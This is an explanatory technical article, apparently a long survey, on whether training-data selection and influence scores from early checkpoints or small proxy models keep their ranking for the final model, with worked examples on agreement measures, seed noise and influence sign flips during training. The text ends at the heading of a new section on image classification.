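# Do data selection scores from early checkpoints or small models hold for the final model?

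## What are data selection scores, and what would it mean for them to rank data correctly?

Data selection means training a machine-learning model on a chosen part of the available data. Many selection methods give each training example a number, called a selection score, sort the examples by score and keep those on one side of a cut-off. The score usually comes from running a model on the example and recording its loss (the penalty for a wrong or unconfident prediction) or the gradient of that loss (how much the loss would change with a small change to each parameter).

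The target model is the fully trained model for which someone is choosing data. The scores usually come from a proxy model, which is smaller or trained more briefly, or from an early checkpoint, a copy of a model's parameters saved early in training. People who prune data with these scores assume that the ranking also holds for the target model. Whether it does depends partly on the score and partly on the standard used to judge the ranking. At least three standards are in use, and a score can meet one while failing another.

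### Why prune, and why not score with the target model?

Much of the text and images scraped from the web teaches a model little. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt* (Mindermann, Brauner et al., 2022) distinguishes noisy examples, whose labels are wrong or ambiguous, from redundant ones, which the model has already learnt. On Clothing-1M, a set of a million web images with unreliable labels, the paper's selection method reached the accuracy of ordinary shuffled training in one eighteenth of the steps, and its final accuracy was 2% higher.

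Language-model pretraining shows a smaller gain. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) scored 7.6 billion tokens of web text that had already passed hand-written filters, selected subsets by score, and trained models of 124 million parameters on them. Keeping half of the text improved test perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text, explained below) by 0.97% over training on everything, and keeping 30% improved it by 0.80%. All the models trained for 8,000 steps, repeating the smaller sets more often, so selection improved the data but did not save training compute.

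Scoring with the target model itself would remove the problem of transfer, but that model does not exist until after the training run that the selection was supposed to improve. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, also call the problem "circular", because every checkpoint after the first epoch (one pass through the data) depends on which data went into training, so the scores and the selection depend on each other. They instead take scores from the checkpoints of a short warm-up run of four epochs on a random 5% of the data. Marion and colleagues avoid the circularity by scoring with one model and training another. Both are forms of static selection, which means scoring the data once, before the main run, and keeping that choice throughout.

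### The families of score

Let θ be a model's parameters, z a training example, and z′ an example from the reference set, the held-out data whose loss the selection should lower. The model's loss on z is ℓ(z; θ), and the gradient of that loss is ∇ℓ(z; θ). The influence of z is the change in loss on some test data from adding, removing or reweighting z.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the classical estimate of influence from robust statistics into machine learning. Suppose that z gets a tiny amount of extra weight ε in the training loss and the parameters settle at the new minimum. They move by −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ) for each unit of ε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The chain rule then gives the effect on the loss at z′:

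I(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(z′; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

A negative value marks a helpful example, because more weight on it lowers the loss. Removing z from a set of n examples means setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in loss is −I(z, z′)/n. The Hessian accounts for the other examples by measuring how quickly their loss rises as the parameters move in a given direction. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that these predictions closely matched the actual changes after removing examples and retraining.

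That derivation requires θ to be the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss. The loss of a deep network is not strictly convex, and an early checkpoint is not near a minimum. Practitioners add a damping constant to the diagonal of H to keep the inverse from becoming too large. They also approximate the inverse, since the compute needed to calculate it directly grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

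Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the minimum altogether. Their method, TracIn, follows the training run step by step. When gradient descent with step size η uses z, the parameters move by −η∇ℓ(z; θ), and to a first approximation the loss on z′ falls by η times the inner product of the two gradients. Adding this up over every step that used z would mean replaying the whole run, so in practice the sum covers a handful of checkpoints θ₁, θ₂ and so on:

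TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(z; θᵢ) · ∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ)

Here a positive value marks a helpful example, the reverse of the convention above. With a single checkpoint, the sum reduces to gradient similarity, the inner product or cosine between the two gradients. LESS uses the cosine and replaces the training gradient with the update from Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Xia and colleagues found that short answers produce larger gradients, so using the raw inner product filled the selection with short examples and made the resulting models markedly worse. The terms of the sum can differ in size and even in sign between checkpoints.

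The influence function and TracIn measure different things, as duplicates show. If a dataset holds two copies of a sentence, deleting one changes almost nothing, so the influence of each is close to zero. TracIn scores each copy by how much the loss fell in the training steps that used it. The near-zero influence is the right figure for deciding whether to drop one copy, but it is badly wrong for deciding whether to drop both.

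TRAK starts from the idea of a datamodel, a function that predicts a model's output on z′ from the list of examples in its training set. A linear datamodel gives each training example a fixed weight and adds up the weights of those present. Fitting the weights directly can take tens of thousands of retrained models. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, estimate them from a handful. They replace the trained model with its linear approximation around its final parameters, which turns a neural classifier into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. They multiply those gradients by a random matrix, which shrinks them from millions of entries to a few thousand while roughly preserving their inner products. To this small regression they apply a known leave-one-out formula. For one model the result is

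τ(z′) = φ(z′)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

where φ(z′) is the compressed gradient of the model's output at z′ (the log-odds of the correct answer), Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all the training examples, and Q is a diagonal matrix holding, for each training example, one minus the probability that the model gives to its correct label. The outcome is a list with one weight per training example. Park and colleagues then average over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and shrink the smallest weights to zero. The formula has the same skeleton as the influence function, with ΦᵀΦ in the place of the Hessian. Q has a consequence worth noticing: an example that the scoring model already predicts with near certainty gets a weight near zero, so the stage of training at which the scoring happens enters the score directly.

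Other scores do without z′. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed two of them for image classification:

GraNd(z) = E ‖∇ℓ(z; θₜ)‖

EL2N(z) = E ‖p(x; θₜ) − y‖

GraNd is the length of the example's gradient at training time t. EL2N is the length of the error vector, which is the predicted class probabilities p for the image x minus a label vector y with a one at the true class and zeros elsewhere. E denotes an average over training runs with different random starts, ten in the original experiments. The justification is that removing an example z from a training step changes the speed at which the loss on any other example falls by at most a constant times the length of z's gradient. A low score therefore means that dropping the example is fairly safe at that step. A high score is much less informative, because large gradients can cancel one another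 and neither formula distinguishes helpful examples from harmful ones, such as mislabelled images, which also have large gradients.

Perplexity is the commonest score for text. For a passage z of T tokens it is the exponential of the average loss per token:

PPL(z) = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(tokenₜ | earlier tokens) )

Text has low perplexity when the scoring model predicts it well. The formula does not determine which part of the ranking to keep. Marion and colleagues trained new models separately on the bottom, middle and top of the ranking, and the middle worked best. Models learn little from very predictable text, and much of the very unpredictable text is presumably junk.

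Mindermann and colleagues met the same trouble with raw loss. In their controlled experiments the examples with the highest loss or gradient norm were overwhelmingly those with corrupted labels. Their reducible loss subtracts a second model's opinion, as it were, of how hard the example ought to be:

RHO(z) = ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θₕ)

where θₜ is the model in training and θₕ a model trained only on held-out data. A mislabelled image has a high loss under both, so the difference is small, and an image already learnt has a low first term. What survives is material that is learnable and not yet learnt. The first term changes as training proceeds, so this score belongs to methods that rescore continually: at each step the program draws a large batch, scores it and trains on the top of it.

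| Score | Ingredients | Reference or held-out set? | Examples to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | gradients and Hessian at the trained parameters | yes | most negative, with the sign used above |
| TracIn, gradient similarity | gradients at one or more checkpoints | yes | highest |
| TRAK | compressed gradients from several models | yes | highest |
| GraNd, EL2N | gradient or error norm, averaged over runs | no | high, though label noise collects at the very top |
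| Perplexity | loss of a language model | no | often the middle |
| Reducible loss | loss of the current model minus that of a held-out model | yes | highest |

The one exception to the third column is self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss, which needs no reference set. Pruthi and colleagues used it to find mislabelled images, because a model tends to learn a wrong label mainly from the mislabelled image itself.

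### Three tests of correctness

The most direct way to check a proxy model's ranking of training examples is to compute the same score on the target model and compare the two rankings. This check, score agreement, requires only one trained target model and isolates the error introduced by scoring with an early checkpoint or a small model. But perfect agreement would show only that the proxy reproduces the target's scores, which may themselves be uninformative. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) compared several influence methods on small handwriting datasets. The methods whose scores changed least between training runs, including gradient inner products and cosines, were also the worst at identifying training examples that the experimenters had deliberately poisoned.

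A more demanding check, called effect prediction, is whether the scores predict how the target model's loss changes after retraining on changed data. Researchers can remove single examples, as Koh and Liang did, or train on many random subsets. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* that the test usually requires retraining hundreds or even thousands of models, which limits it to small models. They also found that the training epoch of the scored checkpoint had a large effect on how well the scores predicted the results of retraining, and that a later epoch could do worse than an earlier one, for reasons they leave open. So when an early checkpoint's scores disagree with the final model's, the early scores could be the better predictors of the final model's behaviour.

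Practitioners want a good training outcome. To test for this, they can train the target model on the selected data, train another on a random selection of the same size, and compare the two. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) ran this test in *Small-to-Large Generalization* on a language model with 760 million parameters, using data chosen by smaller proxy models. They separately tested effect prediction on image classifiers. The outcome test is coarse because it yields one number for a whole selection, and many quite different selections may train equally good models.

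A good outcome therefore does not require faithful scores. For the Clothing-1M result, Mindermann and colleagues computed the held-out term of their score with a single small network that had trained for 37 times fewer steps than each target and reached only 62% accuracy. They used it for 40 training runs across five architectures, and the targets still trained faster. Accurate scores can also lead to a poor selection, because examples interact. In an example from K and Søgaard, removing either of two neighbouring points leaves the decision boundary where it was, but removing both moves it completely. Selecting by accurate scores for each point alone would drop both. Paul and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when they kept only the small fraction of examples with the highest EL2N or GraNd scores, and they suspected that this had removed whole groups of ordinary images from the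 training set.

### Measures of agreement

The usual way to compare two rankings is the Spearman correlation, which ranges from −1 for reversed orders through 0 for unrelated orders to 1 for identical ones. With n examples and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an example's two ranks. It takes every example's rank into account, but in pruning, an example's rank affects training only by determining whether the example is kept. Top-k overlap, the share of the top k examples that two rankings have in common, directly measures agreement on which examples to keep.

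The two measures can disagree even on a set of ten examples. Suppose the target model ranks the examples in order from A to J, and the budget allows for keeping two.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| Early checkpoint | C | D | A | B | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| Small proxy | A | B | J | I | H | G | F | E | D | C |

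The early checkpoint would select neither of the two examples that the target model ranks highest, even though most readers would call its Spearman correlation excellent. Four examples have moved by two places each, so Σd² is 16 and the correlation is 1 − 96/990, or 0.90. Its top-two overlap is zero, while a random pick would have an expected overlap of 20%. The small proxy selects exactly the right pair, although its correlation is only −0.02 because it has scrambled everything below second place.

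Real scores show a milder form of the same thing. K and Søgaard repeatedly trained a small network on handwritten letters, changing only the random initialisation, and compared the gradient cosines from each pair of runs. The average Spearman correlation was 0.82, but the top tenths of the two rankings shared only 35% of their members, against 10% by chance. They reported the overlap because people usually care about the highly influential examples, and *Make Every Example Count* (2023), a study of self-influence in noisy language datasets, used both measures for the same reason. Some papers now also measure the correlation among only the shared examples. *ZOIF* (2026), which estimates influence without computing gradients, compared its scores with gradient-based ones on a language model of about a billion parameters. The two top-10,000 lists shared between 16% and 27% of their members, against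 about 5% by chance, and the Spearman correlation among the shared examples was between 0.27 and 0.41. When the best examples are in the middle of the ranking, as with perplexity, the overlap has to be measured over the band that the selection keeps, not the top.

Effect prediction has its own measure, the linear datamodeling score or LDS, which Park and colleagues defined. Draw m random subsets D₁ to Dₘ of the training data, train a model on each, and record its loss on z′. Then add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset to get a predicted loss, and correlate:

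LDS = Spearman( actual losses after training on D₁ … Dₘ , predicted losses from summed scores )

In their experiments, m was 100, each subset held half of the data, and they trained five models on each subset. They averaged the final figure over 2,000 test examples. An LDS of 1 would mean that the scores order all the subsets correctly, but real values are far lower. Khaddaj and colleagues, using TRAK, got at most 0.21 on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset. LDS is also measured on random halves of the data, which resemble one another much more than any of them resembles the top 5% by score. A decent LDS is evidence that a method can predict the effect of mild, scattered changes to the data, but selecting data by score is a larger and more concentrated change.

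When choosing between whole datasets, researchers compare data recipes, which are candidate training sets defined by their sources, filters, deduplication and mixing proportions. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of recipes for which a small experiment picks the one that wins at the target scale. Magnusson and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, used it to compare 25 pretraining corpora, which form 300 pairs. Like the Spearman correlation, it can be high even when the small experiment leads to a bad choice. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) works out the worst case for those corpora. A small experiment that ranked the worst corpus first and ordered all the others correctly would misjudge only 24 pairs and score 0.92, but choosing its top-ranked corpus would lose 7.6 points of benchmark accuracy.

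All these measures can hide or exaggerate a ranking reversal, in which data ranked better with one model, checkpoint or budget turns out worse with another. Two examples with almost equal scores may swap places without consequence, but a swap across the cut-off matters when the examples have very different effects. No rank-based measure can distinguish these two kinds of swap.

### The ceiling set by random seeds

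If the same network is trained twice on the same data, with different random seeds for the initial parameters and the order of the examples, the two models will differ, and so will any scores computed from them. The target model's ranking is therefore one of a range of possible rankings, and we can't expect a proxy to agree with it better than the same model retrained with a different seed would.

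Even the supposed ground truth, leave-one-out influence, can vary greatly between training runs. K and Søgaard measured it exactly, by removing examples and retraining a small network on roughly a thousand images. Between runs that differed only in initialisation, the Spearman correlation of the results was 0.04 on one dataset and 0.004 on the other, because removing one image in a thousand has a tiny effect compared with changing the seed. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) similarly traced the variation in true influence to initialisation and the make-up of the batches, and recommended treating each influence value as a distribution. In K and Søgaard's experiments, gradient similarity summed over checkpoints was far more consistent between runs, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.94. That consistency helps scores agree with each other, but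 it cannot help much with predicting leave-one-out influence, which barely correlates between runs.

For subsets of the data, as opposed to single examples, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the ceiling a formula. Let λ be the variance in a model's output that comes from the seed, divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. If the experimenter averages R seeds for each subset, then

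measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Seed noise lowers the correlation between predicted and actual outputs because it increases the variance of the actual outputs but, being unrelated to the scores, adds nothing to the covariance. Adding more subsets does not reduce this effect, which shrinks only with more seeds per subset.

To estimate λ, Vary and colleagues trained models on hundreds of subsets with 20 to 40 seeds each. The typical value was 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs), 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, and 0.19 for the language model BERT fine-tuned on a question-answering task. By the formula, with one training run per subset, a flawless score would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 on CIFAR-10, against 0.85 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for BERT. With five runs per subset, the number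 Park and colleagues used, the CIFAR-10 maximum rises to 0.77. The formula is for ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but in Vary and colleagues' tests the Spearman version differed by at most about 0.02. The values may differ between tasks partly because the two language models started from fixed pretrained parameters, while the image classifier started from random ones each time.

Noise in the scores lowers the ceiling further, by a factor of the same form, with the number of scoring models in place of R. This is why so many methods average scores over several models. Paul and colleagues found that pruning with scores from a single network worked less well than pruning with scores averaged over ten. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) used 1,000 models and compared the self-influence rankings from separate groups of them. The rankings converged as the groups grew,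 and the spread of individual values became negligible at around 500 models per group. Training 500 large language models for this purpose is impractical, so single runs remain the norm at that scale, and their scores vary. *f-INE* (2025), a method designed to account for training randomness, cut the relative spread of scores across three seeds by 64% compared with LESS.

A correlation between early and final scores therefore means little unless it is compared with the correlation between finished models trained from different seeds. If a checkpoint's ranking correlates at 0.6 with that of the finished model, and two finished models also correlate at 0.6, this measure shows no loss from scoring early. If the two finished models correlate at 0.95, the loss is serious. Averaging scores over seeds raises both correlations, but the scores then measure the data's average effect across many models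 rather than its effect on one. A developer who trains a large model once uses only one seed, and no score computed in advance can predict the part of the model's behaviour that comes from that seed.

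## Why would the ranking of examples change as a model trains?

Gradient similarity relies on the same one-step approximation as TracIn. A gradient step on example z lowers the loss on a test point z′ by about the step size times the inner product of their gradients, so the loss rises if the inner product is negative. The error grows with the square of the step size, so the approximation is reasonable when steps are small, as *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) notes.

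Both gradients depend on the parameters θ, which change during training even though the examples stay the same. A score from step 1,000 predicts the effect of a training step taken from the parameters at that point. The ranking holds later only if the gradients stay aligned in roughly the same way.

### A sign flip worked by hand

A linear model with two weights is enough to show the problem. The first feature represents something all animals share, and the second separates mammals from birds. A dog has features (1, 0.5) and a sparrow (1, −0.5). The true weights are (1, 1), so the model should output 1.5 for the dog and 0.5 for the sparrow. Both weights start at zero, and the model trains on the two animals using gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) to minimize half the summed squared error.

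Write u and v for the amounts by which the two weights still fall short of 1. The loss is u² + v²/4, and gradient flow gives u = e^(−2t) and v = e^(−0.5t). The shared weight closes its gap four times as fast, because the rate for each weight is the sum of the squares of its feature over the two animals, 2 against 0.5. The residuals (target minus prediction) are

dog: e^(−2t) + 0.5e^(−0.5t)

sparrow: e^(−2t) − 0.5e^(−0.5t)

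Each example's gradient is minus its residual times its features. The inner product of the two feature vectors is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the gradient similarity is 0.75 times the product of the residuals. It starts at 0.75 × 1.5 × 0.5, or about +0.56, and falls to zero at t = ln 2/1.5, or about 0.46. By t = 1 it is −0.055, so a small training step on the dog would increase the loss on the sparrow, whereas at the start it would have reduced it.

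At the start, both predictions are too low, and a training step on the dog example raises both. By t = 1, the shared weight has grown to 0.86 and the other weight to only 0.39. The model now outputs 1.06 for the dog, which is still too low, and 0.67 for the sparrow, which is too high. A step on the dog example still raises both predictions, so it now increases the error on the sparrow.

A third example that shares no features with the sparrow always has a score of zero for the sparrow. The dog ranks above this example before t = 0.46 and below it afterwards, even though the overlap between the dog's features and the sparrow's never changes in this model. In a deep network, the internal features also change during training, which can cause the alignment to drift too.

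In this example, two weights can fit both animals exactly, so with enough training the sparrow's loss reaches zero whether or not the dog was in the data. The flip affects how fast the model learns about sparrows, but not its final loss on them.

### The classical formula away from a minimum

Gradient similarity has a clear meaning at every checkpoint, but the classical influence function, −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z), does not. It describes how a minimum of the training loss shifts when the weights on training examples change, and an intermediate checkpoint has not reached a minimum. The loss still has a slope there, so further training would move the parameters even if the example weights stayed the same.

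The Hessian H causes further problems. A large network usually has directions in which its parameters can move without changing the loss. H is then singular (it has no inverse), and there is no unique response to the extra weight. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes this problem. H can also be indefinite, meaning the loss curves downwards in some directions. In either case, the classical formula is undefined, according to *Steering by Influence* (2026).

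Even in a model with one parameter, a small change in curvature can reverse an example's score. Suppose both gradients equal 1 and the curvature is 0.01. The formula gives −100, which means the example is very helpful. If the curvature drifts to −0.01 and the gradients stay the same, the formula gives +100, which means the example is very harmful. The formula is undefined when the curvature is zero.

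Besides damping H, practitioners usually replace it with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation with no negative curvature for the common losses. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the modified formula approximates the response of a different training objective, constructed so that the current parameters are already optimal. This objective changes the weight on one example while penalising changes to the parameters and to the model's predictions. The paper deliberately excludes the effect of further training, which makes sense for explaining a finished model. Someone choosing data from an early checkpoint needs to include that effect, since most of the training is still to come.

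*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) recovers influence functions as a limit of differentiating through the training process, without assuming convexity. This partly supports the classical formula, because the convexity assumption in its original derivation may be less essential than it looks. But a result that holds in the limit does not necessarily describe a checkpoint early in the run.

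### Influence as a covariance of losses

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by replacing the single checkpoint with a cloud of parameter vectors around it. If w* is the checkpoint, a parameter vector w has probability proportional to

exp( −Σₖ βₖ ℓₖ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² )

where βₖ is the weight on training example k, normally 1, and γ sets how tightly the cloud stays around w*. The Bayesian influence function, or BIF, of example i on example j is the rate at which j's average loss over the cloud changes as βᵢ increases. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −ℓᵢ(w). Differentiating the normalising constant subtracts off the product of the two averages. What remains is a covariance:

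BIF(i, j) = −Cov( ℓᵢ(w), ℓⱼ(w) )

Suppose we nudge the parameters in many random ways. If the nudges that lower the dog's loss also tend to lower the sparrow's, the covariance is positive and the BIF is negative. As with the classical formula, a negative value means the dog helps the sparrow.

The definition doesn't require a minimum or an inverse. Near a minimum, its leading term is the classical formula with damping γ. When γ is much larger than the curvature, this term reduces to gradient similarity, scaled down and with its sign reversed, so the argument about dogs and sparrows still applies. The definition also covers examples the model has not yet seen, which is the usual case in data selection. Their current weight is 0, and the derivative measures the effect of adding them.

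To estimate the covariance, Kreer and colleagues start at the checkpoint, take many noisy gradient steps while the γ term pulls the parameters back, and record the losses along the way. On CIFAR-10, the resulting scores predicted the losses of retrained models about as well as EK-FAC, a leading layer-by-layer approximation to the classical formula, and better than TRAK or gradient similarity. On a fine-tuned language model of 14 million parameters, the scores did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. The cloud also changes from checkpoint to checkpoint, so *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares examples only within a checkpoint and does not compare absolute values between checkpoints.

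### Why influence should change in stages

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use the BIF to predict when influence will change. Their starting point is singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe for models whose loss has flat directions. It describes an idealised Bayesian learner that spreads its belief over regions of parameter space and favours the region with the lowest value of

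nL + λ log n

where n is the number of examples seen, L is the average loss at the best point of the region, and λ measures the complexity of the solution there. With little data a simple solution wins even if its loss is higher. As n grows the first term dominates, and belief moves to a more complex solution that fits better. If the complex solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 5, the switch comes at around 4,200 examples. Lee and colleagues call such a switch a phase transition and the regions phases.

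Suppose the learner puts probability π_U on the old phase U and π_V on the new phase V. The covariance of two losses then splits into parts:

Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = π_U Cov_U(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) + π_V Cov_V(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) + π_U π_V (μᵢᵁ − μᵢⱽ)(μⱼᵁ − μⱼⱽ)

Here μᵢᵁ is the average loss of example i within phase U, and the other averages are defined the same way. The first two terms are the within-phase influence. The last term is the between-phase influence, which arises because the average losses differ between the phases.

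Either part of the covariance can flip the sign of an example's influence. The within-phase covariance may be positive in U and negative in V, in which case the sign stays flipped for as long as the model is in V. The between-phase term lasts only as long as the transition, because its factor π_U π_V is 0.25 when the phases are equally likely, 0.09 when the split is 90 to 10, and close to zero before and after the transition. If moving to V lowers the dog's loss by 1 and raises the sparrow's by 0.3, the term adds −0.075 to the covariance at the midpoint, which makes the dog look more harmful there. The peak is largest for the examples whose losses differ most between the two phases.

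Data selection scores from a checkpoint in the middle of a transition may not be typical of the training before or after it, while scores from a checkpoint in an earlier phase may stay wrong for the rest of the run.

The split allows flips but doesn't require them. If the covariances are similar in both phases and the average losses barely change, the influence barely changes either. The theory also concerns Bayesian learners that accumulate data, whereas real networks train by stochastic gradient descent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the two is the main theoretical gap, so the evidence for flips in real networks comes largely from their experiments.

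### Dogs, sparrows and pines

Their controlled experiment uses a dataset of eight living things, each with some of 15 features arranged in a hierarchy: animals and plants, then mammals and birds among the animals, then individual species. A two-layer linear network with 50 hidden units learns to produce the features of each item. Like the model worked by hand above, it learns broad distinctions first, but it does so in sharper steps. Each distinction has a strength s in the data, and the network's own strength on it follows

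g(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / ( e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/g₀ )

where g₀ is its tiny starting value and τ sets the time scale. This is an S-shaped curve that stays flat, rises quickly and levels off. It reaches half its final height at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/g₀ − 1), so the network learns a distinction of twice the strength in about half the time. The plateaus between the rises are the stages.

While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, training on the dog example improved its performance on the sparrow and worsened it on the pine. Once the network began learning to tell mammals from birds, the dog example started to worsen its performance on the sparrow too. The influence peaked when the network's internal representations of the two groups separated.

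Lee and colleagues checked this by leave-one-out retraining: they removed the dog, trained again, and compared the two runs' losses on every other item throughout training. The differences rose, fell and changed sign in much the same pattern as the BIF. Some of that agreement comes from tuning, because they had picked the sampler settings that best matched retraining. But a formula they derived by hand from the network's learning curves gave the same pattern, and the damped classical influence function showed the same trend. The sign changes are therefore unlikely to be caused by the Bayesian estimator.

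A second retraining experiment tested timing by removing the dog for only 100 epochs, starting at different points of a 10,000-epoch run, and adding up the change in loss over those 100 epochs. Removing the dog around epoch 3,000 hurt the cat most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the cat most, because by then the network was learning to tell the two apart. The critical window for the sparrow came earlier, since the network separates mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats.

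Both experiments measured losses during training. The equations above imply that the network eventually fits all the items it trains on, so here too removing the dog would change when the network learns the other items, but not how well it finally fits them.

### Brackets and repeated patterns

Lee and colleagues then studied language models. They worked mainly with a 14-million-parameter model, the smallest they used from the Pythia family, which has many published checkpoints. They sorted tokens into classes by their role in structuring text, such as opening delimiters, closing delimiters and word endings. They then averaged a normalised BIF, which is a correlation between losses, over all pairs of tokens from two classes.

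Very early in training, training on opening delimiters helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa. This soon reversed, as in the dog and sparrow example, and training on either kind increasingly hurt predictions of the other as the model learnt to tell them apart.

Tokens in repeated patterns behaved differently. Models learn to continue such patterns through induction heads, which are attention heads that raise the probability of B after A if A was followed by B earlier in the text. The average influence between these tokens strengthened for about 30,000 steps, starting at around step 128, and then weakened. Because the published checkpoints are far apart at the crucial stage, Lee and colleagues also trained their own copy of the model and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. The influence between the repeated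 halves of different sequences rose suddenly just after the induction heads began to form, while the influence between the unrepeated halves did not.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Lee and colleagues on a transformer with 3 million parameters. They multiplied the loss on induction tokens by 4 during one 500-step window and left the other 14,500 steps unchanged. They varied the window between runs but kept the initial parameters and data order the same.

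| Window of extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Before step 2,000 | delayed, or never became stable |
| Steps 2,000–2,500 | similar timing to the control, but the peak lasted longer |
| Steps 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 against about 7,000 in the control |

The BIF in the unmodified control run had indicated this outcome. Extra weight was harmful while the induction tokens were still interfering with one another, but it sped up learning once their influence on one another was rapidly becoming more helpful.

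The result is striking, but the evidence is limited. Each window had one run from one set of initial parameters, and the experiment measured the strength of an attention head, not the model's loss. It also compared different times for only one kind of data. Showing that the ranking changes would require comparing induction patterns with other data at each of those times.

### From single targets to a reference set

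Data selection usually aims to lower the average loss on a reference set of many examples, rather than the loss on a single example or class of token. The gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients, so an example's score against the set is the average of its scores against the members. If some of those individual scores change sign during training, the changes can cancel out in the average.

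The two-weight model shows what averaging can and cannot do. Let the reference set consist of the dog and the sparrow, equally weighted. Positive scores are helpful again here:

| Time | Dog's score for the sparrow | Dog's score for the set | Sparrow's score for the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 1.69 | 0.44 |
| 0.46 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.055 | 0.093 | −0.010 |
| 2 | −0.025 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

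The dog example helps the set throughout training because it lowers its own loss by more than it raises the sparrow's. The sparrow's score turns negative for a while, but the dog's score is always higher, by 1.25e^(−2.5t), so the ranking of the two examples never changes.

Averaging does not always preserve the ranking, however. Suppose there are two new candidates, one with features (1, 0), which can affect only the shared weight, and one with features (0, 1), which can affect only the other weight. Their scores against the same reference set are e^(−4t) and 0.25e^(−t). The first candidate scores higher at the start, 1 against 0.25, but lower at t = 1, 0.018 against 0.092. Both scores stay positive, so neither candidate ever does harm. The first falls behind because the model has already learnt most of what it can from that example. For a broad reference set, this seems a more likely cause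 of a ranking reversal than a sign flip.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) also argues that data that helped a language model form an ability can become redundant, while other data becomes useful once the model has the prerequisites. It defines the value of a change to the data as depending on the checkpoint, the data mixture and the remaining training budget. It is a position paper with no new experiments, so it does not establish how often reversals happen.

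The language-model results of Lee and colleagues fall between a single target and a broad set, because the flip between opening and closing delimiters is an average over many pairs, but only within two narrow classes. That average included pairs with opposite signs. When they separated the brackets by type, opening and closing brackets of the same type could help each other later in training if they were curly, square or angle brackets, but not if they were round.

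*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that is closer to ordinary data selection. The researchers computed gradient similarity between Pythia's training examples and held-out sets of 1,000 texts from each of four subject areas. Early in training, examples from the target's own area were heavily over-represented at the top of the ranking, and this advantage became more spread out later. The rankings changed, but technical text did not consistently overtake literary text. That reversal does appear when the same researchers measure how far each example moves the model towards its final parameters.

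An example can help a model learn something sooner without helping it learn it better. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced the growth of induction heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used influence functions to find the training samples that mattered most to the heads, then retrained the models. Removing up to 10% of the samples, chosen by score, delayed or suppressed the heads, and duplicating high-scoring samples made them form sooner, but the heads eventually reached similar strength either way. Removing or duplicating random samples had almost no effect.

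Chen and colleagues also took high-scoring samples from early, middle and late stretches of the data and substituted them into steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads were emerging. Samples from every stretch worked better than random ones. This is compatible with the timing effect that Lee and colleagues found, because Chen and colleagues varied where the samples came from but used them all at the same point in training. For this one skill, an early score that favored repetitive text would have identified useful data, even if training on that text too soon would have hindered the heads.

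## How early in training can image-classification examples be scored?

Sign changes like those in the previous section arise when a score measures how much an example helps one particular target. EL2N and GraNd, the error and gradient norms used to prune image datasets, are not tied to a target, and a network may separate easy images from hard ones long before it finishes learning either kind.

### A tenth of the way through training

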